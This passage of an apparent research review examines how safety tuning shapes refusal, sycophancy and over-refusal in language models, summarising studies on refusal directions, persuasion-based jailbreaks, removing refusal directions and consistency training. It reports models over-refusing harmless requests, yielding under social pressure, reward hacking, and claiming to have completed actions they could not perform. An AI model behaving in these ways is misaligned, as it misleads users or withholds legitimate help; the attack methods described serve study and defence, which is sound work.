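| Reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

The Qwen results support the paper's conclusion that a model can recover its refusals if it still recognises harm, but the Llama results don't. Reflection helped the fine-tuned Llama model about as much as the one trained by reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning had damaged its explicit judgements. Kabir and Tiganj call the effect on fine-tuned models negligible, but a fall from 4.9 to 2.5 is not negligible.

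After reinforcement learning, the models also claimed to have completed actions they had no means of performing and invented information about things that don't exist. Llama accepted false premises of this kind 16% of the time before training and 97% after. Fifty further training steps that rewarded it for admitting its limits reduced this to 2%, but left its compliance with harmful requests nearly unchanged. Recognising harm, refusing, and representing its own limits therefore seem to be separate behaviours that training can change one at a time.

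This evidence comes from changing a model's weights, which a persuasive prompt doesn't do. It shows that recognition and refusal *can* separate, but not that they do so in an ordinary jailbreak. Kabir and Tiganj also ran each kind of training only once per model, and they caution that supervised fine-tuning may have done more damage partly because of training settings they couldn't match.

### Do base models already refuse?

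Many base models refuse harmful requests before any chat tuning, which suggests that safety tuning doesn't create the refusal switch. Given harmful requests in a chat-like format, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both the base and chat models refused about 3% of harmless requests.

Some of this may come from assistant-style text in the pretraining data, which is likely for Qwen and possible for Gemma. LLaMA 1 is a better test because Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT's release. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. But its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction barely reduced them, so chat tuning may have changed the mechanism more in that model.

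Different tests give different results on whether the base model has the same refusal direction as the chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found directions in base models and applied them to the tuned versions. The table shows refusal scores, where 1 means the model refused everything.

| Model and test | Tuned model unaltered | With its own direction | With the base model's direction |
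|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, harmless prompts, direction added | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmless prompts, direction added | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, harmful prompts, direction removed | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful prompts, direction removed | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Removing the base model's refusal direction from Qwen's chat model lowered its refusal score from 0.85 to 0.13, almost as much as removing the chat model's own direction did. The paper concludes that neither base model's direction works in the chat model, but this is true only for Gemma. Transfer from the chat model to the base model is more successful. In both families, adding the chat model's direction to the base model induces refusals, and removing it suppresses them.

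The two results are compatible. The direction found in a base model that refuses only some harmful requests may mix harm with refusal, while the chat model yields a cleaner direction that already has some effect in the base model. Refusal in these two families then looks at least partly inherited from the base model, with tuning making it more frequent and changing how the model represents it. For the installed view, this means even the switch isn't entirely new, though tuning may have made it easier to trigger.

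### Refusal as a target

An adversary may also want to *trigger* refusals instead of getting past them. Over-refusal is the everyday version of this problem.

Researchers often measure how much a model refuses harmless requests with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python program. A scorer searches each reply for refusal phrases and calculates the share of replies that contain one. The result means little without a second test on harmful requests, because a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score. Searching for phrases also misses deflection, so the scorer would count vague advice about computer safety as an answer to the Python question.

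Zhao and colleagues' detector helps explain these mistakes. It correctly classed as harmless 100% of the harmless requests that Llama 2 refused, 78.5% of those that Llama 3 refused and 91.6% of those that Qwen2 refused. The models mostly represented these requests as harmless but refused them anyway, presumably because of surface features such as alarming words. Models trained to resist planted instructions make similar mistakes.

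In March 2026, researchers reported that outsiders can provoke refusals in a range of models and so deny service to legitimate users. Research from 2025 showed that an ethical framing can instead suppress refusal.

If refusal depends only on an accurate judgement of harm, it is hard to explain why a model can be provoked into refusing harmless requests. A moral appeal might suppress refusal by weakening the link between recognising harm and refusing, or, as some persuasion does, by making the model represent the request internally as harmless.

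Of the behaviours considered so far, provoked refusal comes closest to satisfying the three claims of the installed view. Safety data teaches models to refuse, a surface feature can trigger the refusal, and the user gets a worse result than a helpful-only model would probably give. This is somewhat uncertain because base models also refuse, and a helpful-only model may keep part of that tendency.

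The damage from a refusal depends on what the model is doing. If a chatbot refuses to give someone a recipe, they can rephrase the question, but a refusal in an automated system may stop a task with nobody there to notice.

### Is it a fault of current training?

A shallow or concentrated switch may result from current training methods, and better training could then remove it. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, trained four models to refuse while gradually disabling the neurons that refusal depended on most, so other parts of the network had to take over. They re-enabled the original neurons at the end of training.

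The table compares the models before and after this training. The first measure is how harmful the answers are, scored from 0 to 1, after an attacker removes the refusal direction. The second is the percentage of harmful requests the models fulfilled, averaged over ten kinds of prompt attack. The third is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts they refused.

| Model | Direction removed | Prompt attacks | Over-refusal |
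|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 → 0.08 | 41.6 → 13.2 | 2 → 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48.3 → 17.8 | 5 → 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53.1 → 33.0 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 → 0.09 | 68.8 → 27.2 | 3 → 1 |

The prompt attacks included role-play, persuasion and claimed authority, none of which Dashtbani and Dmitrienko added to the training data. Claimed authority worked on 60.9% of requests to Llama 3 before the training and 22.5% afterwards. If safety tuning generally made models easier to manipulate, more of it should have raised the attacks' success rates.

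It is less clear that spreading safety through the network caused the improvement. The researchers also gave Gemma ordinary preference training, without disabling any neurons, and tested it against an attack that targets safety neurons. The attack scored 0.71 on the original model, 0.52 after ordinary training and 0.23 after the full method, so disabling neurons accounted for about 60% of the improvement. They report this comparison only for that attack, so the gains against persuasion may come more from the extra safety examples.

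The over-refusal figures are also too favourable, because the training data included 150 of the 250 XSTest prompts and the test used the other 100. Even so, training on such prompts doesn't guarantee a low rate. Deep Refusal, a rival defence whose training also drew on XSTest, made Llama 3 refuse 48% of the harmless test prompts. A developer who strengthens refusal in that way gives an adversary more opportunities to provoke refusals.

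The effects of safety training can also extend deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with standard DPO in three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the successive tokens of unsafe replies. The staged version's total suppression was about three times as strong. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged version also made the models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening words. Standard DPO is "shallow" in the sense that its effect is strongest near the start of the reply, though some effect continues past the first few words.

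OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes training that judges whether the model's output is safe, instead of teaching the model to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse. OpenAI reports that this made models more helpful and safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. A model that can give a safe partial answer has less need for an all-or-nothing switch, so if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one, the user may lose only part of the answer. But an adversary might still get the model to give less than it should.

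## Whether sycophancy and unsafe compliance have the same cause

Most of the evidence that models yield to pressure comes from questions with a right answer. A model that correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then backs down when a user objects, is agreeing with something false. A model that gives in to a request for dangerous instructions is doing what its developers trained it to refuse. If both failures have the same cause, the findings on sycophancy help explain jailbreaks, and training a model to keep its correct answers when users object should also help it keep its refusals.

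Sycophancy and unsafe compliance could share a cause in the finished model, if the same components produce both, or in training, if the same training created both. Either could be true without the other, because one stage of training can create a separate mechanism for each behaviour, and behaviours learned at different times can rely on the same existing mechanism.

### Social pressure on refusals

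Social pressure can reduce refusals. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of human persuasion on GPT-4o mini: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of belonging to the same group). The two objectionable requests were for an insult and for help making a drug. The model complied 72.0% of the time under persuasion and 33.3% in control conversations. Shapiro puts the sample at 28,000 conversations.

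The study tested only two requests, and insulting a user who asks for it hardly harms them. GPT-4o mini also complied a third of the time without any persuasion, so its refusals were already weak. Meincke and colleagues now call the study preliminary. Their larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), covers 126,000 conversations with three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion raised compliance in these models too.

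That shows that the two failures resemble each other. To find out whether a model that abandons correct answers under pressure also complies with unsafe requests, researchers have to apply the same pressure in both cases.

### The same arguments on knowledge and safety

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, did this with 2,246 multiple-choice questions, half of which they set aside for training. There were 1,300 questions on professional and academic knowledge and 946 on safety, and each safety question had one safe option. When a model answered correctly, it received three turns of argument for a wrong answer. When it answered wrongly, the arguments were for the right one. The arguments either just repeated the answer or used one of six kinds of appeal, such as evidence, expert opinion or emotion. The table shows the percentage of answers that had changed after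 the third turn, for five of the nine models and the average of all nine.

| Model | Knowledge, right to wrong | Safety, right to wrong | Knowledge, wrong to right | Safety, wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1 | 12.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3 | 24.4 | 96.4 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.8 | 26.6 | 95.2 | 90.1 → 61.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.2 | 80.6 | 98.3 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 71.7 |
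| Average of nine | 79.3 | 52.2 | 93.2 | 54.2 |

In the last entry for Gemma 2, 61.1% of answers changed, and the model's overall accuracy on safety questions was 90.1% after the corrections.

Safety answers changed less than knowledge answers on average, but models that switched from right to wrong answers more often on one tended to do so on the other, with a correlation of about 0.83 across the nine models. This is the best evidence so far that the two failures have something in common. It is limited because there are few models, several from the same families, and because both tests use the same format. A model that follows any confident statement about a multiple-choice question would score badly on both. Gemma 2 shows that the two rates can also diverge.

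GPT-4o also rejected most valid corrections, so its firmness on safety isn't simply good judgement. Like Mou and colleagues' multiple-choice queries, the test measures only whether a model picks the safe option, so the result may not carry over to requests for harmful instructions.

Tan and colleagues also found that newer versions of three open models gave up correct safety answers more often than older ones. The rate rose from 81% to 94% for Llama, from 46% to 67% for Mistral and from 44% to 75% for Qwen. They suggest that preference training may be making models more agreeable. That is possible, but successive versions differ in much more than their preference data.

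Simply repeating a wrong answer overturned 76% of the open models' correct answers, while emotional appeals overturned about 66%. For OpenAI's two models, repetition worked 32% of the time and an appeal to evidence worked 41% of the time. The open models seem to have been responding to the assertion itself, much as tuned models give in to an objection that comes without a reason.

### Different kinds of pressure

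The effect of social pressure varies even on purely factual questions. In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, An, Song and colleagues (2026) tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The system instruction told the model to put either truth or the user's satisfaction first, and the researchers switched four styles of pressure on or off: giving orders, belittling the model, making approval conditional, and insisting on the user's version of reality. The resulting 32 combinations let them estimate the effect of each style separately.

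To measure deference, they planted a wrong answer in the user's message and had another model judge whether the reply endorsed it. Their regression codes each style as −1 when off and +1 when on, so turning on a style with coefficient β multiplies the odds of deference by e^(2β). The table converts their coefficients to these multipliers for four of the models.

| Model | Giving orders | Conditional approval | Insisting on the user's reality |
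|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | × 6.7 | × 6.9 | × 109 |
| Qwen3-8B | × 2.6 | × 1.1 | × 4.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | × 0.58 | × 2.1 | × 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | × 0.55 | × 0.62 | × 1.2 |

The odds ratios of 1.1 for Qwen3-8B and 1.2 for Gemini are too close to 1 to distinguish from chance. GPT-5's ratio of 109 is very large, but the odds it multiplies may have been tiny. Insisting on the user's reality is also close to giving an instruction, so a model that goes along with it may be showing instruction-following rather than sycophancy. Wei and colleagues would call that a case of competing objectives.

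An and colleagues found that giving orders made GPT-5 more deferential and Gemini 2.5 Pro less deferential on the same questions. They didn't include any harmful requests, but if one style of pressure can have opposite effects in two models, there is little reason to assume that its effect on a model's factual answers will predict its effect on refusals.

### Moral judgements

Moral questions might seem a natural bridge between facts and safety. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, gave nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two options, and added a claim that experts or most people favoured one of them. Across all conditions they collected 972,000 responses. Their measure compares how often a model yields when yielding helps with how often it yields when yielding hurts:

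A = share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure / share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure

On factual questions, models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones, and A averaged 1.58 across models. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and abandoned 37.1%, and A averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure regardless of its direction.

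Before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral benchmark only 50.3% of the time, which is chance level. With two options, both helpful and misleading pressure push a model from its own answer to the other one. If its answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, the "right" and "wrong" ones are effectively random samples of the same set, and it will abandon both at about the same rate. That alone would make the ratio of the two rates close to 1. Kim and Flanigan take the low accuracy as a sign that models lack a stable reference for moral questions. That may be true, but the ratio adds little evidence for it.

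More usefully, they found that misleading pressure overturned 41.2% of moral answers and 19.3% of factual ones among answers to which models gave a probability above 90%, so moral answers can be less stable even when a model appears sure. They also classified 500 written chains of reasoning in which a model had given in. On factual questions, about 35% of these reached the correct answer and then gave the other one. On moral questions, only 16% did, and in 82% the pressure had affected the reasoning itself. A model can evidently work out the right answer and still give in, much as some models comply with requests that they internally represent as harmful.

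Across the nine models, the rates of harmful yielding on factual and moral questions were only weakly correlated (about 0.19). This is largely because of one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which abandoned 67.9% of its correct factual answers but 11.5% of its correct moral ones. Without it the correlation is about 0.77, but excluding a model after seeing the results makes that figure weak evidence. Even a strong correlation would be limited evidence about unsafe compliance, because judging whether someone else acted wrongly is a different task from refusing to help.

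### Training a model to ignore the pressure

A second line of evidence comes from remedies. If one treatment cures both sycophancy and jailbreaks, perhaps they are the same illness. The main candidate is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a prompt with added pressure as it would have responded without it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The procedure is simple:

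1. Take a plain prompt, such as a question about Australia's capital.
2. Make a second version with pressure added, such as a user's preference for Sydney.
3. Record how the model handles the plain version.
4. Train the model to handle the second version in the same way.

The two variants differ in what they record. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's written answer and uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make the model give that answer to the pressured prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) records internal states and trains the model to reproduce them:

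loss = average of ‖state with pressure − original state without pressure‖²

The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Neither variant needs anyone to write a target answer, but both depend on the model answering the plain prompt well. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only cases where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

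BCT and ACT did about equally well on sycophancy but not on jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, each averaged over two benchmarks.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

On one of the jailbreak benchmarks, BCT cut the success rate from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests, partly because of how the researchers chose among training settings. Preference optimisation on the same pairs also worked well against jailbreaks, but it was the least effective method against sycophancy in this model.

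The same variant wasn't best for both sycophancy and jailbreaks. This might be because the two failures work differently inside the model, but it could also be because of how ACT is trained. ACT trains only on the tokens after the added pressure, so it has almost nothing to train on when a jailbreak puts text at the end of a prompt, a weakness Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. In their sycophancy examples, the question and its options came after the user's opinion, which gave ACT much more to train on.

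BCT and ACT seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely raised the probability of the target answer. Two treatments can therefore reach a similar sycophancy score through different changes to the model, which is a reason not to infer a behaviour's mechanism from a treatment that reduces it.

### A remedy that doesn't discriminate

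Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied what a model learns from this training. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods, one acting on attention patterns and one on how often the model gives the suggested answer. All four methods made the models less likely to follow a user's suggestion, by about the same amount whether the suggestion was correct or wrong.

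The researchers divided the fall in following correct suggestions by the fall in following wrong ones, and would have counted a ratio of 0.5 or less as selective. The ratio was between 1.10 and 1.36 in seven of the eight combinations of model and method. It was 3.55 in the eighth, BCT on Llama, because BCT hardly reduced the following of wrong suggestions there. This lack of selectivity isn't very surprising, since a model can satisfy the training objective by ignoring every suggestion, and 80% of the suggestions in the training data were wrong.

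The improvement also generalized poorly. Training always placed the suggestion before the question, and when the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the harmful yielding. Gains were smaller on five other kinds of misleading cue than on the trained kind, and BCT produced almost none on Llama. The trained models still used the attention heads that carry suggestions to the answer. Resetting those heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

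Gupta and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but their result suggests a possible problem for safety. Context should sometimes change an answer. A pharmacist who asks about dangerous doses has a better claim to a full reply than an anonymous user, although the model usually can't verify who is asking. If consistency training is as indiscriminate on harmful requests as it is on quiz questions, it will protect against false claims of authority by making the model discount all such claims, including true ones.

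Preference training can work better if its examples include good reasons to change an answer. Tan and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to resist misleading arguments and another to resist them while accepting valid corrections. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

| Training | Knowledge, right to wrong | Safety, right to wrong | Knowledge, wrong to right | Safety, wrong to right |
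|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 96.7 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 71.7 |
| Resist only | 6.6 | 0.7 | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| Resist and accept | 73.5 | 14.0 | 89.4 | 70.3 |

The balanced training nearly solved the problem on safety questions but made only a modest difference on knowledge questions. The two problems could have separate mechanisms, but the difference could also reflect what the model knew. After training, it picked the safe option 89% of the time before any argument, and answered only 38% of the knowledge questions correctly. A model that can tell which option is safe can check an argument against that knowledge, which it can't do if it has half guessed a fact about law or chemistry.

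### When the plain answer is already bad

Consistency training can stabilise bad behaviour as easily as good behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. To induce sycophancy, they trained models on maths problems in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it, and the models then confirmed wrong answers too. The table shows how BCT and ACT changed the rate of three kinds of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs each.

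| Misbehaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The rise in sycophancy under BCT could be chance, but the rise under ACT occurred in nearly every run. Africa and Mani reconcile this with Irpan and colleagues' earlier success by pointing out that those models usually gave sound answers to plain prompts before training, whereas their own already gave sycophantic ones. That is plausible, but their example of a plain prompt is a maths problem containing no claim for the model to agree with, so it is hard to see how an answer could be sycophantic.

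They also suggest a broader explanation, that a pressure towards consistency preserves agreement because it takes much the same form in every reply, but disrupts reward hacking because it varies from task to task. If so, the method's effect depends on how stable a behaviour is, regardless of its origin. The method also affects sycophancy and reward hacking differently, although the two are often treated as related. But these models learned sycophancy by imitation, so the result is only weak evidence about sycophancy learned from a reward.

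Ordinary post-training seemed to keep consistency training from making models more sycophantic. In Llama 3.1, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average when the researchers started from base models, but barely changed when they started from Instruct versions. They credit RLHF, but the comparison can't separate its effect from those of SFT or safety data.

In their experiments, the average score on StrongREJECT, which scores how far a model helps with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. None of the training was meant to affect refusals. The starting score had little room to fall, and further fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals by itself. Still, a developer who used consistency training to reduce sycophancy would be unwise to assume that it had also reduced unsafe compliance.

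### From a shared remedy to a shared cause

The fact that consistency training works on both sycophancy and jailbreaks doesn't show that they have the same cause. It works on both because, in each case, an addition to the prompt spoils a response that was right without it. Distracting facts and mislabelled examples also fit this description. Developers also make a separate set of training pairs for each failure, so the training could work on both even if they had nothing else in common.

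Transfer between the two behaviours would be stronger evidence of a shared cause. If training a model to ignore wrong suggestions about geography also made it refuse unsafe requests under persuasion, the two behaviours would probably share some mechanism. Irpan and colleagues trained and tested each failure separately, so they did not test for this transfer. A large transfer from facts to refusals would be surprising, because in Llama the improvement carried over poorly even from one kind of misleading cue to another.

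Locating sycophancy and unsafe compliance inside a model could also help show whether they have the same cause. If resetting the attention heads that carry a user's suggestion restored refusals that persuasion had overcome, then persuasion would work through the same mechanism in both cases. If resetting them had no effect, the mechanisms would differ, but the same training could still have created both.

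The answer may depend on the kind of jailbreak. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, persuasion often interfered with Llama 2's recognition of harm, but nonsense strings did not. A persuasive jailbreak might share a mechanism with sycophancy even if a nonsense string does not. Averaging over all kinds of attack would hide such a difference.

If unsafe compliance under pressure appears later in training than sycophancy, that is weak evidence that the two have separate causes. Base models already defer to suggestions, but they refuse less often than chat models. Researchers can measure how easily pressure overcomes refusals only once a model refuses, so unsafe compliance under pressure will tend to show up later even if it draws on the older tendency to defer.

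A training stage that moved sycophancy and unsafe compliance in opposite directions would be stronger evidence that they have different causes. Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem allows for this, because a reward can favour agreement on ordinary questions and refusal on harmful ones. Kabir and Tiganj came close to showing it when they trained a model to stop accepting false premises and its compliance with harmful requests hardly changed.

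## Experiments that would tell an installed weakness from distribution shift

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models that differ in several ways at once, which is why it fits more than one of the four views. A researcher with an open training recipe could change one thing at a time. Five tests would do most to separate the views:

1. **Removal:** train two models from the same base on the same general data, and leave the safety data out of one.
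2. **Dose:** repeat this with several amounts of safety data, and see whether the weakness grows with the amount.
3. **Matched input:** compare prompts that apply pressure with prompts that are equally unfamiliar but apply none.
4. **Added examples:** add neutral training examples in the unfamiliar form, and see whether the failure disappears.
5. **Feature removal:** take out the internal feature that seems to cause the weakness, and see whether the weakness goes while the model's abilities stay.

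The table gives what each view predicts.

| Test | Installed | Distribution shift | Reward-driven | Inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The weakness shrinks or vanishes without safety data | Safety data protects on the forms it covers and does nothing elsewhere | Both models yield about equally, because the rewards were the same | Both models yield about equally, and the base model yields too |
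| Dose | The weakness grows with more safety data | Failures shrink as the data covers more forms | No change, unless safety data alters the reward for agreeing | No steady rise |
| Matched input | Pressure does more damage than neutral input, and safety data widens the difference | Both do the same damage | Pressure does more damage, with or without safety data | Pressure does more damage, in the base model as well |
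| Added examples | Failure under pressure remains | Failure mostly disappears | Failure remains until the reward changes | Failure remains unless the examples teach the model to keep its answer |
| Feature removal | The weakness goes, and the model without safety data lacks the feature or uses it less | No single feature accounts for the failures | The weakness goes, and the feature grows during preference optimisation | The weakness goes, and the same feature already works in the base model |

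The removal test can't distinguish the reward-driven view from the inherited one, since both predict that safety data makes little difference. Distinguishing them requires a third model, trained without preference optimisation, and a fair test of the base model.

### A failure that both models can avoid

The removal test works only if the control, a model trained without safety data, has room to do better than the safety-tuned model. Tests that measure compliance with harmful requests seldom meet this condition. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a model trained without refusals answered 71.0% of disguised harmful requests, so safety data had little room to increase compliance.

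Dropping a correct answer and refusing a harmless request are better outcomes to measure, because a model can avoid both without any safety training. For dropped answers, the two models should also start out about equally firm.

Testing only questions on which a model is confident does not replace a comparison with the control model. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) counts only questions on which a model is fully certain and attributes any remaining yielding to alignment training. On medical diagnosis questions, this filter lowered the measured rate of yielding for Qwen 2.5 32B only from 52.3% to 48.9%. The filter rules out doubt as the reason for yielding, but a model that is certain could still have inherited the tendency to yield from its base model.

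The measurement can also produce a false difference between the two models. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones behave like a single tendency to change the answer. When it has room to reason, the two separate, and correction becomes the larger effect. If safety data made replies shorter, that could look like a change in sycophancy on a test with a tight length limit. The paper recommends allowing full replies and reporting corrections of wrong answers alongside dropped right ones.

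Harmfulness scores can also mistake incompetent answers for unsafe ones. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small chat models on ordinary tasks and then asked them unsafe questions. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science answered many of the questions with a single letter, and an automated safety judge marked many of those answers as unsafe. An incompetent control model could look dangerous for the same reason.

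### A worked example

The removal and matched-input tests are most informative together. The figures below are invented. Failure here means dropping a correct answer.

| Invented failure rates | Under pressure | On matched unfamiliar input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With safety data | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Without safety data | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

Without safety data, pressure adds 5 points to the failures that unfamiliar input causes by itself. With safety data it adds 25. The excess due to safety data is therefore:

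(40 − 15) − (20 − 15) = 20 points

Suppose a safety-tuned model fails on 40% of prompts under adversarial pressure, and a model trained without the safety data fails on 20%. If both fail on 15% of unfamiliar prompts without pressure, the excess is (40 − 15) − (20 − 15), or 20 points. Subtracting the two rates under pressure gives the same result only because the rates on unfamiliar prompts are equal. If the safety-tuned model instead failed on 30% of the unfamiliar prompts, the excess would be (40 − 30) − (20 − 15), or 5 points. Safety data would still have made the model worse, but mostly at handling unfamiliar input in general, which is much closer to what the distribution-shift view describes.

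If pressure added 25 points in both models, that would rule out safety data as the cause and leave the reward-driven and inherited explanations open. If pressure added nothing in either model, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain the failures.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used it to estimate how much training a language model on particular text changes its performance on that text. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if the treatment had made no difference. Here, that means safety data would have raised both failure rates equally if there were nothing special about pressure. Nobody can observe this directly, but trying several kinds of neutral input would at least show whether the answer depends on which kind is used.

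The assumption is hardest to defend when a rate is near its limit. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave in to false pressure less often than o3, another OpenAI model (13.0% against 18.0%). The paper attributes this to a ceiling effect, because GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept claims that it had little room to agree more.

The test also needs a lot of questions. With 500 in each of the four cells, the 20-point excess would have a margin of error of about 7 points. With 70 in each, the margin would be about 19 points, and the excess would be barely distinguishable from zero. More questions won't correct for random variation between training runs. When the Tülu team retrained their 70-billion-parameter SFT model with different random seeds, its average benchmark score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6, so each cell needs several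 models trained with different seeds.

### Matching unfamiliar input

Huang and Zhang have built part of the comparison. They replay a conversation in which the model has already committed to an answer, add one line of pressure and ask the question again. The control version omits that line and is otherwise byte-identical. Any difference between the results of the two versions therefore comes from the added line and not from the question, the earlier answer or the request to answer twice.

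Removing the objection doesn't make a conversation unfamiliar, so the experiment also needs a third version with a neutral remark in the objection's place. The remark should be the same length as the objection and about as surprising, measured by the average log-probability a reference model assigns to its tokens. Where the training data is public, researchers can also count how often similar remarks occur in it. They should settle on these measures before testing any model.

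Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, and the user replies either "I don't think that's right" or "I'm writing this down for my sister". Both are ordinary remarks, so if only the objection makes the model switch to Sydney, distribution shift is a poor explanation.

Safety data may also contain examples of users who insist or claim authority, which would make such pressure more familiar to the safety-tuned model than to the control. A neutral remark that matches the objection in familiarity for one model then won't match it for the other. The cleanest solution is to use a kind of pressure that is equally rare in both training sets, or else to match the remarks separately for each model.

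An experiment can also keep the claim fixed and change who makes it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested models with the same position endorsed either by the user or by an outside source described as reliable. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less willing to follow the reliable source, and in leading models the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87). Much of what looks like sycophancy may therefore be a general tendency to use information in the prompt. If safety data raised deference to users and to reliable sources equally, it would have changed that general tendency, and the effect would have little to do with social pressure.

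These experiments also need several wordings of each kind of pressure. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* used five paraphrases for each of its four kinds of pushback. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging over the paraphrases removed an apparent reversal between kinds. With only one sentence per kind, the researchers would have mistaken an effect of wording for a difference between kinds of pushback.

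### Why both explanations can be true

Any tuning changes the distribution of inputs a model has learned from, and the tuned model then receives inputs that the tuning didn't include. In that sense, every installed weakness that appears in use involves distribution shift. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests presented as role-play, and the model then refuses harmless role-play too. The weakness is installed because the safety data taught the model to refuse. But the model also had no harmless role-play to learn from, so it generalised badly from a narrow set of examples.

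"Installed weakness" and "distribution shift" are both true descriptions of the same failure. They differ only in what a control model trained without the safety data would do. If the control fails equally often on the same role-play, the safety data merely left a gap, but if it answers normally, the safety data made the model worse on that role-play.

### Taking out the safety data

*Tulu 3* removed only the safety datasets from an open SFT mix and retrained its 8-billion-parameter model. The average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. Scores for knowledge on MMLU (62.1 to 62.0) and grade-school maths (76.2 to 76.9) barely changed, while instruction following fell from 72.8 to 71.0.

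A safety average of 74.7 is high for a model trained without safety datasets. Its general chat data includes conversations answered by commercial models, and some of those answers are probably refusals. Removing a dataset labelled "safety" doesn't remove every example of refusing, so this model is an imperfect control.

*WildTeaming at Scale* dealt with that problem by using keywords to filter refusals out of the general data. It fine-tuned the Llama 2 7B base model on about 300,000 general examples, alone or with different kinds of safety data. The safety data included plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised in the elaborate manner of jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resembled each kind. The table gives the results in percent.

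| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless prompts with alarming words refused | Harmless prompts in disguised form refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Plain harmful requests | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Disguised harmful requests | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |
| Both kinds | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Both kinds and their harmless counterparts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |

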